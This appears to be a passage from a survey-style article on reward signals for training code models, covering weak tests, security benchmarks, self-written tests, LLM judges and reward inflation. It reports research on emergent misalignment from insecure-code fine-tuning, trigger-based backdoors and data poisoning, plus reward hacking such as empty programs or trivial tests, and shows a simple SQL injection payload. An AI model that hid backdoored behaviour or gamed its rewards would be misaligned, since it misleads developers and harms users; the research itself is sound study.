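The evaluation had only 105 problems, so the difference in pass@1 amounts to fewer than three problems and the difference in pass@10 to eight. In another experiment in the paper, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own answers. A random mixture of passing and failing programs gave a pass@1 of 32.8%, while failing programs alone gave 34.0%. There is no obvious reason why removing all the passing programs would help, so a difference of that size is probably chance. The larger gain in pass@10 is more convincing.

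Stronger tests may help more in contests than in MBPP because contest suites often share a weakness. If most suites contain only small inputs, a model can earn rewards on many problems with slow, simple methods, and it learns to use them on other problems too. He and colleagues found that 30% of the incorrect model-written programs they examined failed because they exceeded the time limit.

Further improvements to the tests may help less. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) argues that the tests in CodeContests+ are too similar, which limits how much reinforcement learning can gain from them. In its comparison, the scores for CodeContests+ were within 0.6 points of the scores for tests generated by simply prompting a language model.

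## Learning security when ordinary tests do not check it

Better functional tests would still leave most of security untested. A functional test checks that a program gives the right output for an expected input. A secure program must also do no harm on any input, including one that an attacker designed to cause harm. Ordinary use seldom reveals vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), so they can remain for years in software that works.

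### A query that passes every test

These two Python functions look up a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_user_safe(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The first function inserts the name into the text of the query. The second sends the query and the name separately, so the database treats the name only as data. If the test database contains Alice and Bob, both functions return one row for "Alice" and none for "Carol".

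Suppose an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name. The first function builds a query that ends with `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The last condition is true for every row, so the attacker gets the whole table. The second function looks for a user with that exact name and returns nothing. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the query. A functional test could catch the flaw by accident if it used the name O'Brien, because the apostrophe makes the first function crash, but few testers would think to try it.

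If every answer in a GRPO group passes the functional tests, the model learns nothing about which ones are safe. If only some pass, training can push the model away from the safe version. Suppose a group has eight programs, four that build SQL queries safely with parameters and four that build them unsafely by joining strings. Two of the safe programs and three of the unsafe ones pass. Each passing program gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one gets −1.29, so the safe programs average −0.26 and the unsafe ones +0.26, even though the two safe programs that failed did so for reasons unrelated to security.

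Some tests penalise secure code. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write complete web backends. It runs functional tests on each program, then exploits, which are working attacks written by experts. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave a model security requirements for these tasks, and some of its programs then failed the functional tests because the programs were stricter. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with the password "pass1". Using that test as a reward would train a model to accept weak passwords.

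### Removing insecure examples

One way to teach security is to remove insecure code from the training data. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested this on 113,811 Python functions from public repositories. They ran Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known security problems, and removed the 6,965 functions (6%) that it flagged. They then trained two copies of CodeT5, an older family of models with at most 770 million parameters, one on all the functions and one on only those Bandit had not flagged.

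The results are too few to establish much. Xia and Alalfi gave each model five descriptions of security-sensitive functions. For three of them, both models wrote code that didn't work, so its security couldn't be judged. For the fourth, both wrote safe code to read data from a file. The models differed only on the fifth, which was to check whether a user exists in a database. The model trained on all the data inserted the name directly into the query. The model trained on filtered data used parameters, though its code repeated the same condition many times and needed correcting. Filtering didn't reduce correctness, but neither model wrote working code for most of the descriptions.

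Improta and colleagues' much larger experiment is better evidence that filtering works. In both experiments, though, the model can still learn any flaw that the analyser doesn't detect.

Analysers are best at finding dangerous code, such as an outdated encryption function, but many vulnerabilities come from something missing. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes one in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. A single line made the error log available through a web route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. Nothing in the line is dangerous in itself. To detect the flaw, a tool would need the information that the log is private and that this kind of route bypasses the check.

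Flaws of this kind are common. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications that people built by telling an AI agent what they wanted. It found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed ones. The risk was concentrated in broken access control (letting people do things they have no permission to do), injection and faulty authentication. A pattern-matching filter can help with injection but is much less suited to the other two.

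### Labels that say which code is vulnerable

Researchers can also collect examples of vulnerable and safe code from project histories. They usually take a change that fixed a known vulnerability and label the old version of every function it modified as vulnerable. But developers often rename things or tidy up other functions in the same change, and those functions then get the wrong label.

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, audited four such datasets and found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in the real-world ones were inaccurate. Between 17% and 99% of the entries were duplicates, so a model could score well by recognising code it had seen in training. PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024, used stricter labelling rules, removed duplicates and tested models on newer code than they had trained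 on. A model with 7 billion parameters that scored 68.26% on an older dataset scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. (The score, F1, combines how many vulnerabilities a model finds with how many of its alarms are right.)

Better labelling can't solve the whole problem. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that you can almost never tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. The unsafe `find_user` is harmless if the program only calls it with a fixed name, but dangerous if the name comes from a web form. A model trained on labels for single functions therefore has to learn a distinction that often can't be made from the function's text.

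### Rewarding a model for passing an analyser

An analyser can also check a model's own programs during reinforcement learning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a detector for 18 types of security flaw and used it as part of the reward. For SQL injection, the detector traces user input from each place it enters the program to the database call. It reports a vulnerability if any path lacks a safeguard it recognises. The researchers designed it to miss few flaws, even if that meant more false alarms.

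The reward combines the detector's verdict with the test results:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here r_quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, r_function is the share of unit tests passed, and α sets the balance between the two. A program that doesn't run gets −1. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 85 database tasks.

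| Training | Passes the tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on safe solutions | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| Reward from tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Reward from detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Combined reward | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Rewarding the model only for passing tests almost eliminated safe code. The share of safe code also fell from 54% to 5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 46% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model. This was probably because joining strings was a slightly easier way to get the query right, so unsafe programs passed more often, as in the group of eight above. On a broader set of security tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 39% to 35%, so test-only rewards don't always cause a large loss of security, though they do nothing to prevent one.

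The detector alone is also a poor reward. In early experiments, models learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. The combined reward prevents this because an empty program fails its tests. With equal weights, however, a working program with an injection flaw earns 0.5, the same as a safe program that fails every test. Multiplying the two parts of the reward would give both programs zero, but adding them lets a weak model learn one thing at a time. In one example, the smallest model first switched to parameters while still misreading an "or" in the task as "and", and corrected the logic later.

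As in Improta and colleagues' experiment, the detector used in training also graded the results, so the 100% scores show only that the trained models wrote nothing it flags. A model might have learned to satisfy the detector's rules for recognising a safeguard without making the code safe. Yao and colleagues report that training with the detector worked better than training with security tests, by 61.6% to 31.7% on the broader task set, but this comparison has the same bias. Running exploits against the trained models' programs would be a more independent check.

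### Teaching a model to look for weaknesses

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, used neither an analyser nor a reward. They started from the observation that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can often avoid a vulnerability when told to, but don't consider security unless someone asks. Their method turns the instruction into a habit:

1. A language model goes through an ordinary set of programming problems and keeps those whose solutions could contain a vulnerability. This left 1,327 problems.
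2. DeepSeek R1, acting as a teacher, solves each one with a detailed security prompt. The prompt tells it to list the relevant types of weakness, draft working code, and then check and revise the draft.
3. The target model trains on the teacher's reasoning and code, but without the security prompt.

The third step matters most because it trains the model to produce the security analysis in response to a plain request. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100, including the cost of the examples.

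For QwQ 32B, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, a benchmark of short tasks, and from about 18% to 22.0% on BaxBench. Across four models, the share of correct programs that were secure rose by 23 points on both benchmarks, but the share of all programs that were both correct and secure rose by only 9.3 points on CWEval and 2.3 points on BaxBench. The BaxBench gain was small partly because these models write few working backends to begin with. Some programs may also have become secure but stopped working. On programming problems unrelated to security, scores changed by between −6.8% and +2%.

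Models trained only on injection examples also improved on memory-safety problems, and models trained only on memory-safety examples improved on injection problems. This suggests that they learned a general habit of checking for weaknesses, which is hard to teach with a filter or detector because those are tied to particular patterns. However, the student depends on the teacher's knowledge of security and will probably miss any weakness that the teacher regularly overlooks.

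SecPI assumes that models know more about security than they use. Farinha's experiment tests that assumption by separating two kinds of failure: not knowing that a requirement applies, and not being able to meet it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one program for each of 28 BaxBench tasks under three conditions:

| Instructions | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 26 | 17 |
| Task and requirements from a general security manual | 21 | 18 |
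| Task and a list of the weaknesses the exploits target | 27 | 23 |

When given the list of weaknesses, the same model produced six more programs that were both correct and secure, so some of its earlier failures came from not knowing what to protect against. The general requirements raised the share of correct programs that were secure from 65% to 86%, but fewer programs passed the functional tests, so the number that were both correct and secure hardly changed. Some of the programs that no longer passed had real bugs, while others failed for reasons such as the password rule. With 28 tasks and one attempt at each, none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Farinha also wrote the manual being tested.

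### Scoring function and security on the same program

Newer benchmarks test the same program for both function and security, because testing them on separate tasks would hide this conflict. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one called SusVibes from real projects. They found changes that had fixed a vulnerability in an existing feature. For each one, they took the version of the project from before the fix, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it again. The project's existing tests check function, and the tests added with the fix check security.

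Each of the 186 tasks had to pass the usual admission check, and its original vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests. This confirmed that the functional tests in every task accept insecure code. The researchers also reviewed the security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on details of the original fix.

In one task, an agent had to write Django's function for checking a password. Its version returns immediately if the account has no usable password. The secure version does dummy work first so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's function gives the right answer in every case, but an attacker can measure the response times and work out which usernames exist.

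The security company Endor Labs has since run newer agents on these tasks. The first row below comes from Zhao and colleagues, the second from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the rest from Compagna's posts for the company, including *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026).

| Agent and model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
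| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The secure share of working solutions has roughly doubled, but even the best agent in the table, from September 2026, left the known vulnerability in more than half of the features it got working. Both leading models have newer versions. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Endor Labs excludes some tasks with overly strict security tests and doesn't count solutions that it judges a model to have remembered. Compagna reports that counting remembered fixes would have raised Opus 5's score from 32.4% to 46.4%.

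Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human programmer had first written insecurely, so the programmers' original code would score zero. These scores therefore don't show that models write less secure code than people do, and models probably fail less often on ordinary features.

Models can get better at writing working code without getting better at writing secure code. In SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working solutions for 18.3% of SusVibes tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro for 37.1%. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, the share of solutions that were secure fell from 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over three agent frameworks. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, another security company's report, puts the average security pass rate of models at 56%, barely changed over successive editions, and finds that models specialised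 for coding do no better than general ones. That average includes many weaker models, which may be why it doesn't reflect the recent gains of the best ones.

Telling the agent what to protect against helped less on SusVibes than on BaxBench. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet the type of weakness in each task, its rate of secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In a large project, an agent that knows the type of weakness still has to find where it could arise. When the agent had to choose the likely types itself, it listed about seven per task but still missed at least a third of the right ones, and its functional score dropped by seven points.

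BaxBench scores have risen too, though they depend on how good the exploits are. In early 2025, Vero and colleagues found that the best model wrote correct programs for 60% of tasks, and that for the average model, exploits worked on more than half of the correct programs. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet later wrote correct programs for 81% of tasks, and programs that were both correct and secure for 60%. On 40 new tasks that language models wrote for the paper, along with the tests and exploits, the same model was correct 83% of the time but both correct and secure only 36% of the time.

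More thorough exploits account for at least part of that drop. Von Arx and colleagues generated new exploits for the original BaxBench tasks and ran them on the same programs. The new exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure as the original ones had, and a manual review of all 71 found only one unsound. Like other tests, exploits can show that a flaw is present but not that none exists. Security scores based on exploits are therefore upper limits, and a reward based on exploits would accept insecure programs whenever nobody had thought of the right attack.

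### When insecure examples change more than code

Training on insecure code can also affect how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending something dangerous. The original model gave none. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less often.

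Two control experiments help identify the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way. Another was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user requested insecure code for a computer security class. That model showed almost no misalignment, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which harms a trusting user in the original examples but does what the user asked in the security class examples.

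This result is a poor guide to the effects of accidental flaws. Every example in the main experiment was insecure, whereas Bandit flagged only 6% of Xia and Alalfi's functions, and programmers who make ordinary mistakes aren't trying to harm anyone. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect outside code, after training on deliberately wrong advice in areas such as health. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

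In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a developer who didn't know the marker would probably have missed the problem. An attacker could try to create such hidden behaviour by publishing poisoned data for model developers to collect. In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model or its training set. The study doesn't establish how many documents it would take to make a model write working code with a hidden flaw, which is harder than producing gibberish.

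## Using the model's own tests and judgements as the signal

The methods so far depend on a trustworthy source outside the model, such as a project's tests, a reference solution or a program analyser. Many programming tasks come with only a description, but a developer can still sample the model many times and compare the samples. The model can write tests for its own programs, the developer can run the programs on the same inputs and check whether their outputs agree, or a model can judge a program by reading it. How well this works depends mostly on whether the model's mistakes differ from one sample to the next.

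### Programs and tests that check each other

CodeT, a method from 2022, chooses among a model's programs by running them on tests that the model also wrote. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, use it as one of their building blocks. It works as follows:

1. The model writes many programs for the task and, separately, many tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
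3. It groups the programs that pass and fail exactly the same tests.
4. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the highest-scoring group.

Suppose a model writes ten leap-year functions and five tests. The tests expect false for 2023 and 1900, and true for 2024, 2000 and 2100. The last test is wrong, because 2100 will not be a leap year.

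| Functions | What they do | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Give the right answer | 2023, 2024, 1900, 2000 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 2 | Check only divisibility by 4 | 2023, 2024, 2000, 2100 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 2 | Reject every century year | 2023, 2024, 1900 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1 | Gives the opposite of the right answer | 2100 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1 | Crashes | None | 0 |

CodeT picks a correct function, although only four of the ten candidate functions are correct and one of the five tests is wrong. Counting passed tests alone would have left a tie between the correct functions and those that check only divisibility by 4. CodeT also favours functions that behave like many others, and the four correct ones all behave alike, while the wrong ones split into smaller groups.

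Now suppose the model usually omits the century rule. Seven of its ten functions check only divisibility by 4, two are correct, and one returns false for every century year. Two of its five tests repeat the mistake by requiring true for 1900 and 2100. The seven faulty functions pass all five tests and score 35, while the two correct ones pass three and score 6. Even if all five tests had been right, the faulty group would still have won by 21 to 10.

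This result would be worse than a coin toss as a training reward. It accepts seven of the eight wrong functions and neither of the two correct ones, so Youden's J is −0.875. GRPO would give each correct function an advantage of −1.53.

### How accurate the tests need to be

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when counting passed tests favours a right program over a wrong one. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right. Let a be the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A right program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so it passes a share p of the tests. A wrong program passes pa + (1 − p)b of them. The right program's average lead per test is the difference:

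$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b$$

If μ is positive, the right program is almost certain to win once there are enough tests. This can hold even when most of the tests are wrong, provided that wrong programs fail them too. After training, the researchers' tester had an a of 36.5% and a b of 9.1%, so μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are right.

Their results for an untrained model agree with this. On LiveBench, a set of programming problems, only 27.8% of the tests Qwen2.5-14B wrote were correct. Even so, using 16 of these tests to choose among 16 programs raised its score from 36.4% to 51.7%.

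In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a stricter requirement. In their analysis, even with unlimited tests, the share that are right must be at least 1/(1 + c), where c is the average share of a program's branches that the tests run. At least half the tests must therefore be right at full coverage, and at least two-thirds at 50% coverage. The formula for μ gives the same limit if a right test catches a wrong program with probability c and a wrong program passes every wrong test (b = 1).

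The seven faulty leap-year functions are an example of that worst case. Three of the five tests are right, but the faulty functions pass all five, so a and b are both 1 and μ is −0.4. The average μ over many tasks can therefore be well above zero even if the method reliably picks the wrong program on some of them. Wang and colleagues say selection can fail when descriptions are ambiguous or when a task has only two possible outputs. With two possible outputs, any two wrong answers to the same input are identical, so faulty programs and faulty tests are more likely to agree.

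### Training the coder and the tester together

Fan and colleagues turned this kind of selection into a reward. In ZeroCoder, one model alternates between two roles, writing programs as the coder and tests as the tester:

1. The model samples eight answers in each role, and the system runs every program on every test.
2. A selection rule, such as CodeT's, picks a group of programs that agree. These get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
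3. A test earns a reward if a program drawn from the selected group passes it.
4. The test earns a further reward for the share of deliberately broken copies of that program that it catches.

Without the last step, the tester could earn its reward with a test that always passes. The researchers also dropped any problem on which all the programs passed and failed the same tests, since such a problem would give the model little to learn from. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 990 of 5,000 problems. The table shows this model's average score on six sets of problems after 150 steps of training.

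| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 34.7% |
| Tests the model wrote once, before training | 31.1% |
| New tests at each step, but no training as a tester | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder, choosing the programs that pass most tests | 35.1% |
| ZeroCoder, CodeT's rule | 36.3% |
| ZeroCoder, a Bayesian rule with two different settings | 39.8% and 36.3% |
| ZeroCoder, the Bayesian rule adjusted with 10 solved problems | 42.2% |

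Rewarding the coder with tests from an untrained tester didn't help any of the three models in the study. One model's score fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, but the size of the loss is uncertain because almost all of it comes from two sets of 60 problems each, on which the model solved 13 fewer problems. The reward for catching broken copies seems to matter a lot, since the best run's score fell from 42.2% to 35.3% without it.

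The best result without any solved problems, 39.8%, is harder to obtain in practice than it looks, because the other setting of the same rule scored 3.5 points lower and a developer with no trusted tests couldn't have known which to choose. A fixed rule's reliability also changes as the model learns. At times during training, a growing share of the programs that the rules selected failed the official tests, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift.

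The remedy uses ten problems with known solutions and tests. Before each step, the system tries 80 settings of the Bayesian rule on these problems and keeps the one that most often selects a correct program. The ten problems also supply some true rewards, but fixed rules did worse even with the same rewards. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how far to trust the model's agreement with itself.

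Using one model to write both the program and the tests creates another risk if the model can see the program when it writes the tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-A1* that the model can then write trivial tests, because the reward it gets as a coder for passing them makes up for the reward it loses as a tester. ZeroCoder avoids this by showing the tester only the task description, but then the tests can't target weaknesses in a particular program.

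Code-A1 trains two separate models, a coder and a tester. It rewards the coder for passing tests and the tester for writing valid tests that the coder's program fails. In one example, the coder had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero. Its program passed the dataset's own tests but mishandled repeated results, and the tester learned to expose the bug with inputs such as −2 followed by four 1s. When the tester couldn't see the coder's program, a 1.5-billion-parameter coder scored 68.7% on HumanEval with extra tests, down from 72.7%.

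Code-A1 still needs a trusted answer, because it runs each test on a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected output. Averaged over three benchmarks, models trained with Code-A1 scored only 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than models trained with the dataset's own tests. The paper calls those tests human-annotated, but they come from a dataset whose title describes it as synthetic.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester* describes CURE, a system that needs trusted tests but no reference solutions. CURE uses the trusted tests to determine which of the model's programs are right, then rewards the model for writing tests that accept those programs and reject the others. On average across two model sizes, this raised the accuracy of the tests by 37.8 points but the accuracy of single programs by only 5.3. The better tests may be more useful than the smaller gain suggests, because when a 4-billion-parameter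 tester trained this way supplied all the rewards for a 14-billion-parameter coder, the coder improved about as much as it did with trusted tests.

Other systems vary the same idea. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to improve both the programs and the tests that Llama 3.1 8B writes. *CoSPlay* (2026) refines programs and tests together for each problem without training the model. *ATGen* (2025) trains a tester on faulty programs chosen because they pass its current tests. In *ACE* (2026), the model writes test inputs without expected outputs and learns from what happens when programs run on them.

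Papers in this area often describe their methods as free of supervision, but several need trusted information of some kind:

| System | Who writes the tests | Trusted information needed |
|---|---|---|
| *CoSPlay* | The same model | None |
| Lin and colleagues | The same model | None from people or larger models |
| ZeroCoder | The same model | None, or 10 solved problems |
| CURE | The same model | Tests for each training problem |
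| *ACE* | The same model, inputs only | Tests |
| *ATGen* | A trained tester | Tests |
| Code-A1 | A separate model | A reference solution for each problem |
| CVeDRL | A small separate model | Correct programs to train the tester |

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Programs can also check each other without any expected outputs. If two programs give different answers to the same input, and only one answer can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into a measure called incoherence. It is the probability that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on a random input. Let I be the incoherence and E the error, the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. Two programs can disagree only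 if one or both are wrong, so

$$I \le 2E$$

An incoherence of 10% therefore means the error is at least 5%. Incoherence gives no upper limit on the error, because programs that agree can all be wrong.

Incoherence can reveal an error even when a vote picks a faulty function. In the second set of leap-year functions, seven of the ten omit the century rule, so the vote picks a faulty one. But two functions drawn at random disagree on about 0.36% of years, all of them century years, and comparing such pairs on 1,000 random years would reveal at least one disagreement about 97% of the time. If all ten functions omitted the rule, incoherence would be zero and would not reveal the error.

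Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, generating ten programs per task and running them on 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks where a model made errors, incoherence was above zero for 66% on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP, meaning that at least two of the programs gave different outputs for the same input. For GPT-4o, comparing two programs detected 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, and comparing 50 detected about 82%.

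When the programs all agreed, the average error fell from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval. Better models don't necessarily have less of this hidden error. On MBPP tasks where all its programs agreed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 21%, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. Some of the measured error may come from vague task descriptions or mistakes in the reference solutions.

The method needs valid inputs but not their correct outputs. The researchers made their inputs by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs, which a developer with only a description of the task wouldn't have. Their guarantee that a disagreement between programs means an error also requires each input to have exactly one correct output. Two correct programs can disagree when the task doesn't cover an input or when a problem has several correct answers.

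Ranking the 16 models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them with reference solutions. That makes the measure promising for evaluation, but it would be risky as a reward because a model can reduce its incoherence to zero by writing the same program every time, whether or not the program is right. Lowering the sampling temperature already weakens the measure. On MBPP, it detected 81% of GPT-4o's errors at a temperature of 1 but only 54% at 0.2.

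### Judging code by reading it

A model can also act as the verifier. The developer gives it the task description and a program, asks whether the program is correct, and uses the verdict as the reward. This needs neither test inputs nor a way to run the code. Unlike the model verifiers described earlier that predicted the results of known tests, this one also has to work out what the program should do.

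Early code models were poor at judging whether a program was correct. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected "counterfeit" programs, which are wrong but pass a weak check. One was supposed to report whether any two strings in a list have the same length, but it compared each string with itself, so it returned true for every non-empty list. Given equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs, most models judged about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 reached about 80%.

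Most of these models seemed to treat a program as if it did what it was meant to do. When asked to predict a counterfeit's output, they often gave the correct program's output, even though they hadn't been given the task description. They were also no better at judging programs for problems they could solve easily than for other problems. When a model was told only that its program was wrong, its attempt to repair the program was usually less likely to succeed than a fresh attempt at the task.

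The models in that study are now several generations old. Zhang, whose MBPP experiment found little harm from weak tests, later gave a similar task to two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. As judges, they had to distinguish good programs, which pass both the original and the extra tests, from false positives, which pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. The table gives the probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen good program above a randomly chosen false positive, which would be 0.5 if the judge were guessing.

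| Judge | False positives from a 1.5-billion-parameter model | The judge's own false positives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.639 |

Both judges did well on a weak model's mistakes but only slightly better than guessing on their own mistakes. When Zhang had each judge also read the other's programs, all four scores were between 0.59 and 0.64. The stronger models' mistakes were therefore hard for both judges, whichever model had made them. This result doesn't support the explanation that a model can't see its own errors, though the data can't rule out a small additional weakness on a model's own code. Gu and colleagues had also found that models judged their own counterfeits about as well as other models'.

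Telling the judges that they had written a program didn't make them more lenient toward their own code either. MiMo's ratings showed no detectable change, while DeepSeek's tended to become harsher when the attribution was true and more lenient when it was false.

Even the scores just above 0.6 may overstate how useful these judges would be for training. For about 80% of the false positives, the sample contained no good program for the same task. A judge could therefore beat chance by recognising which tasks are tricky, without telling good programs from bad ones. GRPO compares answers to the same task, so that ability would not help. But some programs that fail MBPP's extra tests are correct. If the judges' own false positives include many of these, the scores understate what the judges can do.

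### Signs of correctness inside the model

A judge's verdict reveals only what the model can put into words. Its internal state, the set of numbers it computes while reading or writing each token, may hold more information about whether a program is right. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train in three steps:

1. Have the model write many programs, and label each one right or wrong with trusted tests.
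2. Record the model's internal state for each program.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the recorded state, and test it on new programs.

Zhang describes a 2025 study in which Bui and colleagues decoded correctness in this way from models trained without reinforcement learning. Pre-training on code, some of it faulty, is therefore enough to give a model internal signals that differ between right and wrong programs. Zhang also describes a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, who trained models on an exploitable reward. Of the internal signals the study tracked, the model's assessment of its own correctness changed first. A developer who relied on a probe during training would therefore have to keep checking it against trusted tests.

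Models seem to know somewhat more about correctness than a single program shows. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15 points by using its own tests, which is direct evidence because the model itself supplied everything it needed to choose a better program. The internal signals are weaker evidence, because a probe can find a pattern that the model never uses when it writes code, and part of that pattern may only reflect how hard the task is. Two strong models acting as judges could barely tell good programs from subtly wrong ones, which shows that this knowledge is limited.

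Training a probe still requires trusted tests to label its examples. But a probe trained on a small set of tested problems could estimate correctness on problems without tests. If those estimates are used as a reward, the model could learn to exploit them, as it could with any other verifier.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. The usual formula for n votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

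$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine verdicts recovered at most 11% of what independent judges would have added.

A judge without a reference can also become less reliable as the model it judges improves, so one that works well at the start of training may be much weaker by the end. In another study in the survey, the share of wrong answers that such a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, its Youden's J would then be only 0.17. That study covered mathematics, knowledge and language problems, not code, but Zhang's judges showed the same pattern on programs.

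Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a model is at least as accurate as the judge evaluating it, the judge can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however the evaluator corrects for the judge's bias.

### Rewards that rise without improvement

The reward from a judge can rise even if the model learns nothing. Zhang describes a 2026 study by Zhou in which self-play against a judge with no reference inflated the judge's scores in code and competition mathematics. Zhou then got the same inflation without training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest.

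A judge can become more likely to accept a model's solution to a task even if the model never solves it. Suppose the judge accepts each wrong program with probability 0.3, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one program is then 30% if the model writes one and 94% if it writes eight. Training has a similar effect because it makes the accepted programs more common.

Rewards based on the model's agreement with itself can fail in the same way. In mathematics, a common method treats the most frequent answer in a group as correct and rewards the answers that match it. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the other answers are wrong too, so they correctly receive no reward.

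That protection disappears as the model's answers become more alike. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward increased. One of the studies tested several rewards of this kind on large training sets. All of them eventually made the model collapse, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable set-ups.

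Nobody has shown that the same happens when a model writes both programs and tests. Running code gives more information than comparing final answers, and a test that catches broken programs discourages some empty forms of agreement. But ZeroCoder's runs lasted only 150 steps, too short to rule out a later collapse, and its fixed selection rules had already begun to drift.

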